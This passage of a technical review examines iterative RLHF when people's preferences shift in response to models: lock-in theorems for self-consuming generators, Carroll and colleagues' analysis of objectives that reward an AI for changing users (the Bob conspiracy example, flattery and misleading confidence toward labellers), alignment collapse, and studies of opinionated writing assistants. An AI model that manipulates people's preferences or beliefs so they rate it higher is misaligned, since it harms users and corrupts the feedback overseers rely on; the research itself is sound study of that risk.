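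They illustrate a version of the bound with 60,147 German job seekers, 1,816 of whom had changes in their recorded data after two weeks. The bound on the difference between training loss and population loss is 0.30, with only 0.01 due to sampling error. This guarantee is weak even though only 3% of the sample changed, since random guessing has a log loss of 0.69. The bound is deliberately general, and actual errors may be much smaller.

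In this analysis, the first model has the best guarantee and every refit weakens it, whereas in RLHF theory further rounds improve the guarantee. This is partly because the developer in Rodemann and colleagues' analysis keeps refitting to the same people as they change, and gets no equivalent of the new answers that RLHF collects for comparison. Later rounds still help measure how many people respond, which tightens the bound on what will happen in the population.

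### Finding the best policy with the response included

A stable policy can be worse, by a fixed amount, than the policy with the highest value after people have responded to it. Earlier methods for this setting aimed at stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably finds the highest-value policy in polynomial time.

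The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Change the current policy slightly in a random direction and also in the opposite direction, deploy both versions, and measure the value of each in the environment it produces.
2. Repeat this for many directions. The differences in value give an estimate of the slope, including the effect of people's response.
3. Move the policy a small step in the direction that most increases the estimated value.

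Ordinary retraining omits the response because it improves the policy for the environment that the last policy left behind.

Chen and Huang assume that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, and that every policy visits every state reasonably often. They also assume an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, that is large relative to how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy. Under these assumptions, the value has no local peaks lower than its global maximum. With a uniform π₀, the entropy bonus is equivalent to the KL penalty.

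Their condition is strict. If we treat the two-answer example as a one-step problem in which the rewards of A and B move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the condition holds at β = 0.1 only for c up to about 0.018. But the value has a single peak for c up to 0.1, and retraining has a single outcome for c up to about 0.31.

The number of evaluations is also prohibitive. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ evaluations, or 10,000 for ε = 0.1, before constants and logarithms. Each one requires deploying a policy and waiting for people to respond, so at one a week they would take about 190 years. The evaluations also need more than pairwise labels.

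People may also need several rounds to adapt. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) gives chatbot users as an example, and models each round's environment as depending on the current policy and the previous environment. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges to an approximately stable policy if a penalty on concentrated behaviour is strong enough. The required strength grows like |S|^(5/2)/(1 − γ)⁴, where |S| is the number of states and γ is now the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With ten states and γ = 0.9, this is about 3 million before constants, while the total reward can't exceed 10. A penalty that large would make the policy spread its visits across states as evenly as possible, almost regardless of reward.

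Rank and colleagues also analyse a delayed version, which deploys each policy for several rounds before retraining. This version needs a weaker penalty when the environment depends only weakly on the current policy. A further variant combines data from several deployments of the same policy and converged fastest in their simulations. All these results assume that the influence of past environments fades geometrically. If the developer keeps one policy in place for long enough, people's preferences end up the same whatever models they used before, so the theory excludes permanent changes in taste.

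## A model of users and a generator that change each other

In the two-answer example, we assumed a formula for how people respond to a policy. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) start from one rule for how people's choices change a generator and another for how its outputs change people, and prove which states the generator and its users can end up in.

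The loop in this model is simpler than RLHF. A platform shows users several outputs, keeps the one they pick, and trains the next generator on the picks. The loop has no reward model or KL penalty, and training ignores the outputs users pass over. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same loop with fixed preferences. Some image datasets come from roughly this process. The paper describes how Midjourney offers four images per request and users ask for a larger version of one, which may then enter a public training set.

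### The two updates

Suppose there are n possible items, such as image classes or news topics. The generator in round t produces item x with probability pₜ(x). Each item has a known feature vector φ(x) of length 1, and users share a preference vector wₜ of length at most 1. The reward of an item is ⟨wₜ, φ(x)⟩, which lies between −1 and 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Users see K outputs from the generator and pick one. The chance of picking an output with reward r is proportional to exp(τr), where τ sets how sharply users discriminate. This is the Luce rule, and for K = 2 it is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards multiplied by τ.
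2. The generator retrains on a mixture. A share q of the data consists of users' picks, and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution p_ref, such as real photographs:
 pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − q) · p_ref(x) + q · pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x).
3. Users' preferences move towards the average feature vector φ̄ of the new outputs:
 wₜ₊₁ = (1 − α) · wₜ + α · φ̄(pₜ₊₁).

(The paper writes η for q and β for α. Here β remains the KL weight.)

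The factor Hₜ(x) is an item's share of the picks divided by its share of the outputs. For K = 2, it is twice the chance that x beats a random output of the current generator, so an item that wins 60% of its comparisons has Hₜ(x) = 1.2. As K grows, Hₜ(x) becomes proportional to exp(τr).

If preferences never changed and the generator trained only on picks, t rounds with large K would give each item a probability proportional to p₀(x) · exp(tτr). This is the Gibbs policy with KL weight 1/(tτ). Ferbach and colleagues prove this result for τ = 1. Repeated picking is therefore like RLHF with a KL penalty that shrinks each round.

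Step 3 makes this a model in which users' judgements change. It assumes that people always come to like what they see, which rules out boredom, and that the whole population shares one set of tastes.

### Lock-in

When q = 1, the generator stops changing only if all the items it still produces have equal reward. Otherwise the better ones keep gaining share. Wei and colleagues show that every item has an equilibrium of its own, in which the generator produces nothing else and users' preference vector equals that item's features. This is true even of items that nobody liked at the start. (Balanced mixtures can be equilibria too, such as two unrelated items at 50% each that users like equally, but any slight imbalance then grows.)

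Suppose one item's reward exceeds another's by at least g. In each round, the ratio of the worse item's share to the better item's is multiplied by at most

1 − (1 − e^(−τg)) · (K − 1)/(e^(2τ) + K − 1).

For τ = 1 and g = 0.5, this contraction factor depends on K as follows:

| Outputs shown (K) | Contraction factor | Rounds until the ratio has fallen a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 96 |
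| 4 | 0.89 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 0.61 | 10 |

Showing users more options speeds up the loss of variety, because a weak item has to beat more competitors at once. The bound is loose for small K. With two items and K = 2, the exact factor is between 0.76 and 0.80.

The lock-in theorem proves that an item with a large enough head start takes over completely, but the required head start is very large. If items have unrelated (perpendicular) features, τ = 1 and K = 2, the item must already make up more than 95% of the outputs, and users' preference vector must be within 0.25 of the item's features. For large K, 87.5% of the outputs is enough. The theorem therefore applies only to an item that already dominates the outputs, and it doesn't predict which item will reach that point.

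Smaller head starts can also matter, and how fast users adapt can decide which item wins. Suppose there are two unrelated items, A and B, with τ = 1 and a large K. Initially, the generator produces A only 20% of the time, but users prefer it, with a reward 0.5 above B's. If preferences adapt slowly (α = 0.1), A passes 50% in the fourth round and takes over. If they adapt quickly (α = 0.5), A reaches about 30% and then declines, because users have come to like B, which they see most.

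Wei and colleagues also consider people who respond nonlinearly, for example by changing less when the outputs are very far from their tastes. The single-item equilibria remain equilibria under any response that is zero when tastes match the outputs, but the conditions for reaching them would need a new proof.

### Mixing in reference data

Reference data changes the picture because it keeps returning every item in p_ref to the training set. Wei and colleagues prove that if q is small enough, the generator and the users have exactly one joint equilibrium and approach it geometrically from any start. The proof bounds how much a change in the generator or in preferences can affect the next round, and shows that the reference data dilutes those effects until any two trajectories come together. The condition is

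q · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

L_p bounds the effect of changing the generator, and L_w bounds the effect of changing preferences. At τ = 1, q must be below 0.0028, so more than 99.7% of the training data must be reference data. At τ = 5, the value used in the experiments, users' picks could make up at most about one in ten billion training examples.

Most of this strictness comes from loose constants. The item a user picks is one of K independent outputs, so changing the generator by a total variation distance of D changes the distribution of picks by at most KD. (Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event.) L_p can therefore be K. Changing the preference vector by a distance of D changes the picks by at most τD/2, so L_w can be τ/2. Putting these values into the same proof gives a single equilibrium whenever

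q < 1/(K + τ).

At K = 2 and τ = 1, users' picks can then make up a third of the data. For fixed preferences, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves convergence to a single equilibrium when q is below 1/K, which is one half at K = 2. The result also allows users' choices to vary randomly around a common reward. In this argument, letting preferences move lowers the limit on q by adding τ to the denominator.

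The improved condition is also useless for large K, but some cases can be solved directly. For ten unrelated items with equal shares of the reference data, τ = 5 and unlimited K, solving the equilibrium equations numerically gives a single equilibrium as long as picks make up less than about 43% of the data. Above that, each item has a locked-in equilibrium again. At q = 0.5, the favoured item makes up half of all outputs in that equilibrium, but an even mixture is also stable, so the outcome still depends on the start even though half the data is real.

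### Experiments with image and text generators

Wei and colleagues ran the loop with real generators and simulated users. The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the text experiments used news articles in four categories. They used a classifier to compute the feature vectors and the two update rules to simulate the users.

| Generator | Initial preference | Users' picks in the training data | Result |
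|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching image model | Airplanes | 100% | Airplanes rise from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds |
| Flow-matching image model | Airplanes | 50% | Airplanes settle at around 50% |
| Flow-matching image model | Airplanes or cats | 10% | All classes stay near 10% from either start |
| Diffusion image model | Airplanes | 100% | Airplanes reach 58% to 59% in 10 rounds, in each of three runs |
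| GPT-2 | Sports | 100% | Sports articles exceed 90% in 10 rounds |

When users started with a preference for cats or for science news, the generators got stuck on those classes instead. The results fit the predicted pattern even though the generators learned imperfectly. GPT-2, for instance, produced unequal shares of the four categories even when it trained only on an equal mixture.

The experiments provide much less evidence about how users and generators change each other. With α = 0.01, the preference vector still has 82% of its weight on its starting value after 20 rounds. Users who begin by wanting only airplanes therefore want mostly airplanes throughout, and the generator gives them airplanes, as the theory for fixed preferences already predicts. The two runs with 90% reference data had similar outputs after 20 rounds, but their users' preferences can't yet have converged. The outputs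 are similar partly because no class can exceed 19% when 90% of the data is evenly spread across classes and the generator reproduces its training mixture.

A run with α = 0.3 is a better test. The early outputs were varied, so users' preferences first spread out, which weakened the selection. Airplanes still gained share, preferences then shifted toward them, and the concentration resumed more slowly than at α = 0.01.

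Wei and colleagues also use the reference data to protect particular classes at the lowest cost. In one test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to keep at least 8% of the outputs, and their photographs were the most expensive to collect. An even reference mixture failed at 50% of the training data but succeeded at 80%, at a cost of 65,600 units per round. A mixture almost entirely of the four protected classes needed to be only 33% of the data and cost about 44,000 units per round.

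This protection doesn't depend on the equilibrium theorem. If a third of the data is reference data and 24% of that is frogs, an accurate generator produces at least 8% frogs in every round, whatever users pick. The guarantee covers only the generator's output, so users may still come to dislike frogs.

### Reference data and the KL penalty

Both reference data and the KL penalty pull a model towards a fixed distribution, and with fixed preferences both can give a single solution between that distribution and the highest-reward items. The solutions differ. In the three-answer example, take β = 0.5 for the KL penalty. For the mixture, take q = 0.5, unlimited K and τ = 2, so that one round of picking favours better answers as strongly as the Gibbs formula does:

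| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 0.5) | C (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best policy with the KL penalty | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Equilibrium with half reference data | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The KL penalty raises the share of B, which is better than A. Mixing in reference data lowers B's share, because C gets most of the picks and the reference data keeps A's share at 30% or more. At the mixed equilibrium, J is 0.356, below its maximum of 0.384, so the two methods aren't interchangeable even when they use the same reference distribution.

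The KL penalty and reference data also limit change differently. With a KL penalty, the bounded-ratio lemma from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* limits how far an answer's probability can rise or fall. Reference data keeps each item's probability at or above 1 − q times its reference value, but gives a similar ceiling only if qK is below 1. The equilibrium probability is then at most (1 − q)/(1 − qK) times the reference value. With q = 1/3 and K = 2, items end up between two thirds and twice their reference shares. With large K, a rare item that users strongly prefer can grow to many times its reference share.

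The KL reference has to stay fixed in both cases. If the reward is fixed and each round resets the reference to the latest policy, t rounds are equivalent to a single round with weight β/t, so the penalty fades as it does when a generator trains only on picks.

In an idealized version of RLHF, a strong KL penalty can also prevent lock-in. Suppose that in each round the developer learns users' current rewards, τ⟨wₜ, φ(x)⟩, exactly and deploys the Gibbs policy, and preferences then move as in step 3. Changing the preference vector by a small distance moves the policy's average features by at most τ/β times that distance. If β is above τ, all starting points therefore lead to the same equilibrium. The two-answer example had a single outcome under a strong penalty for the same reason.

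But the calculation assumes unlimited, error-free knowledge of current preferences, which the theorems in the earlier sections are supposed to provide. Wei and colleagues prove nothing about a loop that estimates a reward model from a finite number of comparisons while those comparisons change people's tastes. Zhao, Fu and Pham call their mixing step analogous to a KL penalty but don't treat the two as equivalent. Neither paper bounds the number of comparisons needed to approach the equilibrium, or describes how exploration would affect the equilibrium when people adapt to the exploratory answers too.

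A unique equilibrium isn't necessarily a good one, either. At any equilibrium of Wei and colleagues' model, users' preference vector equals the average features of the outputs, so the developer who chooses the reference data partly determines what users will want.

### Which preferences should score the result

In every locked-in state, users' preference vector matches the only item they see, so that item's reward is 1, the highest possible. If users instead see an even mixture of ten unrelated items and their preferences have adapted to it, each component of the preference vector is 0.1, and so is the reward of every item. Measured by current satisfaction, lock-in therefore scores ten times higher. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the model represents broad tastes as weak ones. But even without the artefact, users who have come to love airplanes and users who have come to love cats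 would each give their own generator the highest possible score.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change both the outside world and θ. The person's reward function at one time can therefore be used to evaluate actions taken at another. If no policy is best under every θ that could arise, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which θ's evaluation counts.

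In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes Bob a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob gives exposure −100 and doing nothing 10. The believer gives exposure 100 and doing nothing −100. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Preferences used for scoring | Always expose Bob | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
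| Initial | −1,000 | 100 |
| Current at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Final | 1,000 | 100 |

If rewards are scored by the user's current preferences, exposure is worthwhile when the horizon is at least three steps, because two later rewards together outweigh the initial −100. Exposure is worthwhile even with a single step if rewards are scored by the user's final preferences, because the step that converted him is then also scored by his preferences as a believer.

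Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Can it reward influencing people? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences at each step | Yes, often | Changes people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | Yes, most freely | Ignores everyone the person used to be |
| Initial preferences | Yes, sometimes | Holds people to outdated wishes |
| Preferences people would have had without the system | Yes, sometimes | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
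| Current preferences, if they evolve as they would without the system | No | May allow little except inaction |
| Immediate reward only | Yes, if influence pays at once | Ignores later harm, as with clickbait |
| One privileged set of preferences | Yes, sometimes | Someone has to choose it |
| At least as good as inaction by every attainable set of preferences (ParetoUD) | Only if all of them approve | Often allows only inaction |

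A system that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can't raise the score just by changing their later tastes, but the best outcome by that standard may still require changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he will hate the life once he has it. A system that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one. If Bob starts as a believer, a system with the same objective keeps him a believer and steers him back if he changes his mind.

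Carroll and colleagues interpret standard RLHF as closest to scoring by final preferences, because labellers judge an answer after it has affected them. They also list RLHF among the methods that score only the immediate reward. Under the first interpretation, flattery and misleading confidence are ways of changing the person who judges the answer. Refitting the reward model periodically may not help, because a person whose preferences are already locked in will ask for more of the same.

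Removing a generator's incentive to influence people would not stop it from influencing them. The generator in Wei and colleagues' model doesn't plan ahead. In each round it only imitates the latest picks and the reference data, yet it locks users in as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues' analysis of incentives therefore covers a different danger from the theorems on lock-in, and a developer could face both.

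Carroll and colleagues argue that no objective based only on the structure of the problem can separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. They replace Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The states, actions and rewards are identical to Bob's, so any rule that uses only these must treat the two cases the same way. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. The description does seem to leave out relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false, but those facts have to come from somewhere other than people's ratings.

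They conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can insist on improvements that every version of the person would accept, which favours doing nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept the second course. They argue that people form many preferences by acting, choosing and using tools, so influence is "neither bad nor avoidable". People often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. Schools deliberately cultivate fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. On this view, a taste acquired from a model can be as legitimate as one acquired from a teacher, and ParetoUD is too conservative because it would often recommend inaction.

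They propose five constraints on how a system may change people:

- It shouldn't set people's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments and values.
- People should endorse the course of events when they look back on it.
- The size and speed of preference change should stay within limits, relative to some baseline.
- The system shouldn't make factual errors worse where these shape preferences.
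- When people's preferences are uncertain, the system should keep their future options open.

Only some of these constraints would rule out lock-in. Users who have come to love airplanes endorse the result when they look back, so the second constraint permits it, just as Bob's conversion is acceptable when judged by his final preferences. The fourth doesn't apply, because a taste for airplanes needn't involve any false belief. The limit on change would rule out a large shift, and the last constraint would rule out losing the other nine classes. But a limit on change needs a baseline and a permitted amount, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline where existing preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

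Keswani and colleagues suggest giving some answers more weight than others to handle legitimate change, and using methods that tolerate noise to handle inconsistency. Comparisons record only which answer won, so a developer would need other evidence to distinguish legitimate change from inconsistency.

The choice of standard also determines which labels are useful for the sample-complexity theorems. Scoring by initial preferences makes r\* fixed again, but comparisons from people whose tastes have since changed are biased evidence about it, and collecting labels in rounds becomes less advantageous. Scoring by the preferences people would have had without the model requires labellers who haven't used it, and they become harder to find as more people use it. Scoring by current preferences keeps every new label relevant but counts lock-in as success.

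## Experiments on retraining loops and on how labellers respond

Only experiments can show whether real labellers' preferences lock in along with a model. The main experiments on online iterative RLHF cannot test this, because their labels come from a frozen "gold" reward model, whose scores count as the true reward, instead of from people. They therefore share the theory's assumption that the probability of each label for a given comparison stays fixed.

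### Retraining with a gold reward model

Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with β = 0.1, using labels from UltraRM-13B, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. Offline DPO used a fixed dataset of 77,000 comparisons. The iterative version started with 25,000 of these and replaced the other 52,000 with comparisons of new answers, collected over three rounds with π₀ as the second policy.

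| Method | New gold labels during training | Gold reward | Gold reward on prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred answers | No | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | No | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Offline DPO with labels from a learned reward model | No | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 2.67 | 2.46 |

GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 prompts. The iterative model won 42 comparisons and the offline DPO model won 13, with 45 ties. But the method in the third row of the table complicates the case for collecting new labels. It fits a reward model to the fixed dataset and uses it to label new answers in several steps. This achieved most of the improvement over offline DPO without any new labels from the gold model.

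The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. The iterative model's answers grew 63% longer between the first round and the third. In a larger experiment with 7 billion parameters, the final model won 30.5% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, but only 24.2% after a correction for length. Xiong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM favours long answers. If so, long answers have higher r\* in this experiment, and the extra length would count as success under a theorem.

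Wolf and colleagues looked more closely at overoptimization. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 or 160 million, and their gold model 7 billion. Each of four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and the KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001). They ran every configuration with eight random seeds, except one that they ran with four.

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at that divergence, and the learned reward followed it more closely. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every configuration.

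The most reliable setup pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the same initial model each time, much as the theory prescribes. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly because those policies had often overoptimized already. In the third and fourth rounds, their average gold reward never rose above zero.

The remaining overoptimization has at least two possible causes. One is that four thousand comparisons is a small dataset, and more would probably help. Another is that a reward model with 70 million parameters may be unable to reproduce the judgements of one with 7 billion. That would violate realizability and leave an error that more comparisons can't remove. The larger reward models did better, which suggests that capacity matters, but four rounds aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

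Experiments like these are a good way to study changed comparisons. Researchers can measure overoptimization directly because the true reward is known, and they can vary the data, the reward model or the optimizer one at a time. The experiments can't detect changed judgements, and some of the practical advice drawn from them, such as pooling the comparisons from all rounds, depends on the fixed label law.

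### Alignment collapse with fixed labels

A different kind of feedback is the subject of Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They point out that the usual policy update treats the reward model as fixed, although the next reward model will depend on the answers this policy gives. Write r̂_π for the reward model that the developer would fit to answers from π. A policy's score after refitting is then

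F(π) = E[r̂_π(x, a)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))].

A small change in π affects F in two ways, so its gradient is a sum of two terms:

- The usual policy gradient measures the effect of giving some answers more often while r̂_π stays the same.
- The steering term measures the effect of the new answers on the next reward model, and so on the scores it gives.

Gauthier and colleagues compute the steering term with influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model's parameters would change if one data point had slightly more weight. The term acts like an extra reward for each answer, and it is positive if giving that answer more often would make the next reward model score the policy's answers higher on average.

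The calculation is simplest when people rate answers with numbers instead of comparing them. Suppose answer B has a true reward of 1 and answer C a true reward of 0, but the reward model can only give both the same score. If the policy produces them equally often, the fitted score is 0.5 for each, so the usual gradient doesn't favour B. But more samples of B would raise the shared score at the next refit, and more samples of C would lower it. The steering term is +0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. Adding it to the fitted score gives the true rewards of 1 and 0.

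In this example the usual update merely misses an improvement. In the "alignment collapse" that Gauthier and colleagues describe, true quality can fall over many rounds because the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. Refitting may correct those scores, but by then the policy is moving towards other overrated answers.

They demonstrate this first in two small simulations. In one, an answer is a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affect its true quality. Quality peaks at one point, but the reward model is linear and can't represent a peak. Standard training puts more and more weight on the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true quality drops. The other simulation uses a small neural network as the reward model and trains it on only the 50 most recent samples. The policy improves at first but never reaches the best answer.

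In both simulations, true quality is a fixed function, so the labels never change and the policy affects only which answers the reward model learns from. Collapse therefore results from a change in which answers are compared. The guarantees are meant to handle such changes, but the simulations don't meet their conditions. The linear reward model violates realizability. The neural network is small, and with five new samples per round, its memory of 50 samples covers only ten rounds, whereas the guarantees rely on fitting all past comparisons.

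Gauthier and colleagues' tests support this explanation. A larger network, with 256 units in each hidden layer instead of 32, largely prevented the collapse. Keeping every past sample also largely prevented it with the small network, although a memory of 500 samples didn't reliably help. Realizability would also make the steering term unnecessary near the solution, because the term is zero when the reward model matches the true reward and has no errors for any answer to correct.

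#### Correcting the update

The remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of the steering term to the reward, because the exact term takes too much computation for a large network. The first approximation, which requires the true reward, lowers the reward of answers that the reward model currently overrates and raises the reward of those it underrates. The adjustment is larger when the score is more sensitive to the reward model's parameters. A second version instead uses the change in the reward model's predictions during its last update. If the update lowered an answer's score relative to a reference answer, the reward model had probably overrated it.

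Gauthier and colleagues tested both on Llama-3.2-1B over 500 prompts. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight candidate answers, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the preferences. Qwen3.5-9B then judged the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
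|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences vs standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using past updates vs standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using true preferences vs correction using past updates | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result overstates what a developer could expect. That version queries the preference model on all eight candidates before choosing one, while standard training queries it only on the chosen answer. With so many extra labels, a developer could pick the best candidate directly. The second version doesn't use these extra labels, and its lead is much smaller. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. Each method also had only one training run, so the test doesn't account for differences between runs.

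The preferences in this experiment are also a poor model of human preferences. Each answer is scored by its probability under the frozen Llama model, so the "true" reward favours text that the starting model was likely to write. A win on TruthfulQA is some evidence that the correction helps, but it doesn't show that the standard policy had collapsed.

If the policy also changed labellers' judgements, foresight could make matters worse. The gradient of F would gain a third term for this effect, and an optimizer that followed the whole gradient would have an incentive to make labellers easier to please, as in Carroll and colleagues' analysis of scoring by current preferences. The correction omits this term, so it doesn't create that incentive, but it doesn't stop the policy from changing labellers' judgements either.

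### Judgements that depend on beliefs about the model

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that labellers respond to what they know about a model. They asked people to help improve a simulated self-driving car by comparing 15 pairs of driving videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error.

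Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing, analysed 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured the safer videos more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, this delta means that a random person who saw the crash would favour safety more than a random person who saw good driving about 65% of the time.

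The groups judged the same set of videos differently, which the fixed label law excludes. The evidence is modest, though, because neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also kept only answers in which participants were extremely confident, and the introductory videos could have affected confidence as well as preference.

Dandekar and colleagues don't regard this response as a mistake. A fast route along a cliff suits an expert driver but not a learner, so labellers should know which kind of driver they are training. In a simulated grid world where the car moved at random half the time, labels that allowed for this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for labels that assumed perfect control. But when the car moved at random 10% of the time, labels that assumed perfect control did better.

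They recommend showing labellers representative behaviour from the current policy between rounds. This could improve the labels, but it would also deliberately make the distribution of labels depend on the policy. A comparison from round 1 would reflect labellers' beliefs about a weaker model, so the algorithm could no longer treat it as equivalent to a comparison from round 20.

The effect is probably smaller for ordinary chatbot answers, because a labeller who reads a complete answer doesn't have to predict what the model will do next. Labellers' beliefs about the model's ability matter more when they judge the first steps of a long task, such as a plan for changing a large program.

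### Opinions after writing with AI

Models can also change people's opinions on the subject of an answer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

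In a survey after the task, 35% of the control group said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had argued for that view. The standardized effect size was 0.22, which is usually considered small. The assistant that criticized social media shifted opinion the other way by 0.19. Few participants noticed any slant. Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

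This was a strong intervention, as raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned side, and the researchers chose a topic on which people weren't too entrenched. The survey came soon after the writing, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* later extended the result to more contentious subjects. In its two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants, attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

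Labellers read a model's text but don't write it, so these results may not fully carry over to them. But reading is also central to writing with AI, according to *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), which draws on interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, and they felt in full control without noticing the suggestions' influence. Labelling consists almost entirely of reading and evaluating, although a labeller's task is to compare answers, not to form an opinion on their subject.

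In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer on 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed, and on 0.3% of those in which it agreed. Labellers don't normally see an AI's answer on a comparison, so this result is most relevant if they use an assistant while they work. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who classified images with the help of a biased system went on making the same kind of error after the help stopped.

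These experiments show that contact with a model can change people's judgements, at least for a short time, but not that the change feeds back into training. None of them followed labellers through successive rounds of RLHF or measured whether people come to like a model's style.

### How large an effect would matter

A defender of the theorems could accept this evidence and reply that the effects are too small to matter. We can get a rough idea by putting Jakesch and colleagues' result into the earlier two-answer example. There, people start with a slight preference for A, and c is the largest shift that exposure to one answer can cause in the log-odds of preferring it. A rise from 35% to 45% is a shift of about 0.42. The two-answer example has a second stable outcome once c reaches these values:

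| β | Smallest c with two outcomes | Outcomes if c = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | One |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | Two |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | Two |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | Two |

So even an effect that is small by the standards of psychology could be enough for lock-in under a weak penalty. This calculation shouldn't be taken too literally, because it assumes that a shift in opinion carries over fully to comparisons and lasts from one round to the next. Halving the effect to 0.21 would leave only one outcome at β = 0.1.

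In this example, exposure can make the less popular answer win only if c is larger than the initial difference in log-odds. With c = 0.42, exposure cannot reverse a preference that more than about 60% of people shared at the start. Lock-in is therefore a danger mainly for near-ties, such as choices of tone, format or emphasis, and is much less plausible when one answer is correct and the other is obviously wrong.

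A developer who relies on small effects needs a strong enough KL penalty, which limits how much training can improve the model. The original guarantee can also fail even when there is only one stable outcome. With c = 0.2 and β = 0.1, every starting point leads to the same result: people's preference for A rises from 51% to 55%, and the policy gives A 88% of the time. Measured against people's preferences before deployment, this policy has a gap of about 0.017, which exceeds ε = 0.01, and more comparisons won't reduce it.

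### Labellers who haven't used the model

Paid labellers may have little contact with the deployed model outside work. A developer could also limit how long each person labels and keep recruiting people who haven't used the model. If the new recruits resemble the old ones, the distribution of labels for a given comparison could stay nearly fixed even while users' preferences change.

But labelling also exposes people to the model, especially those who read thousands of answers from successive versions. Frequently replacing labellers costs money and loses experience, which matters most when the task requires expertise. A more basic problem is that the theorem would then guarantee a good policy for people who haven't used the model, while its actual users might want something else. Rodemann and colleagues analyse a similar mismatch, in which the population responds differently from the sample.

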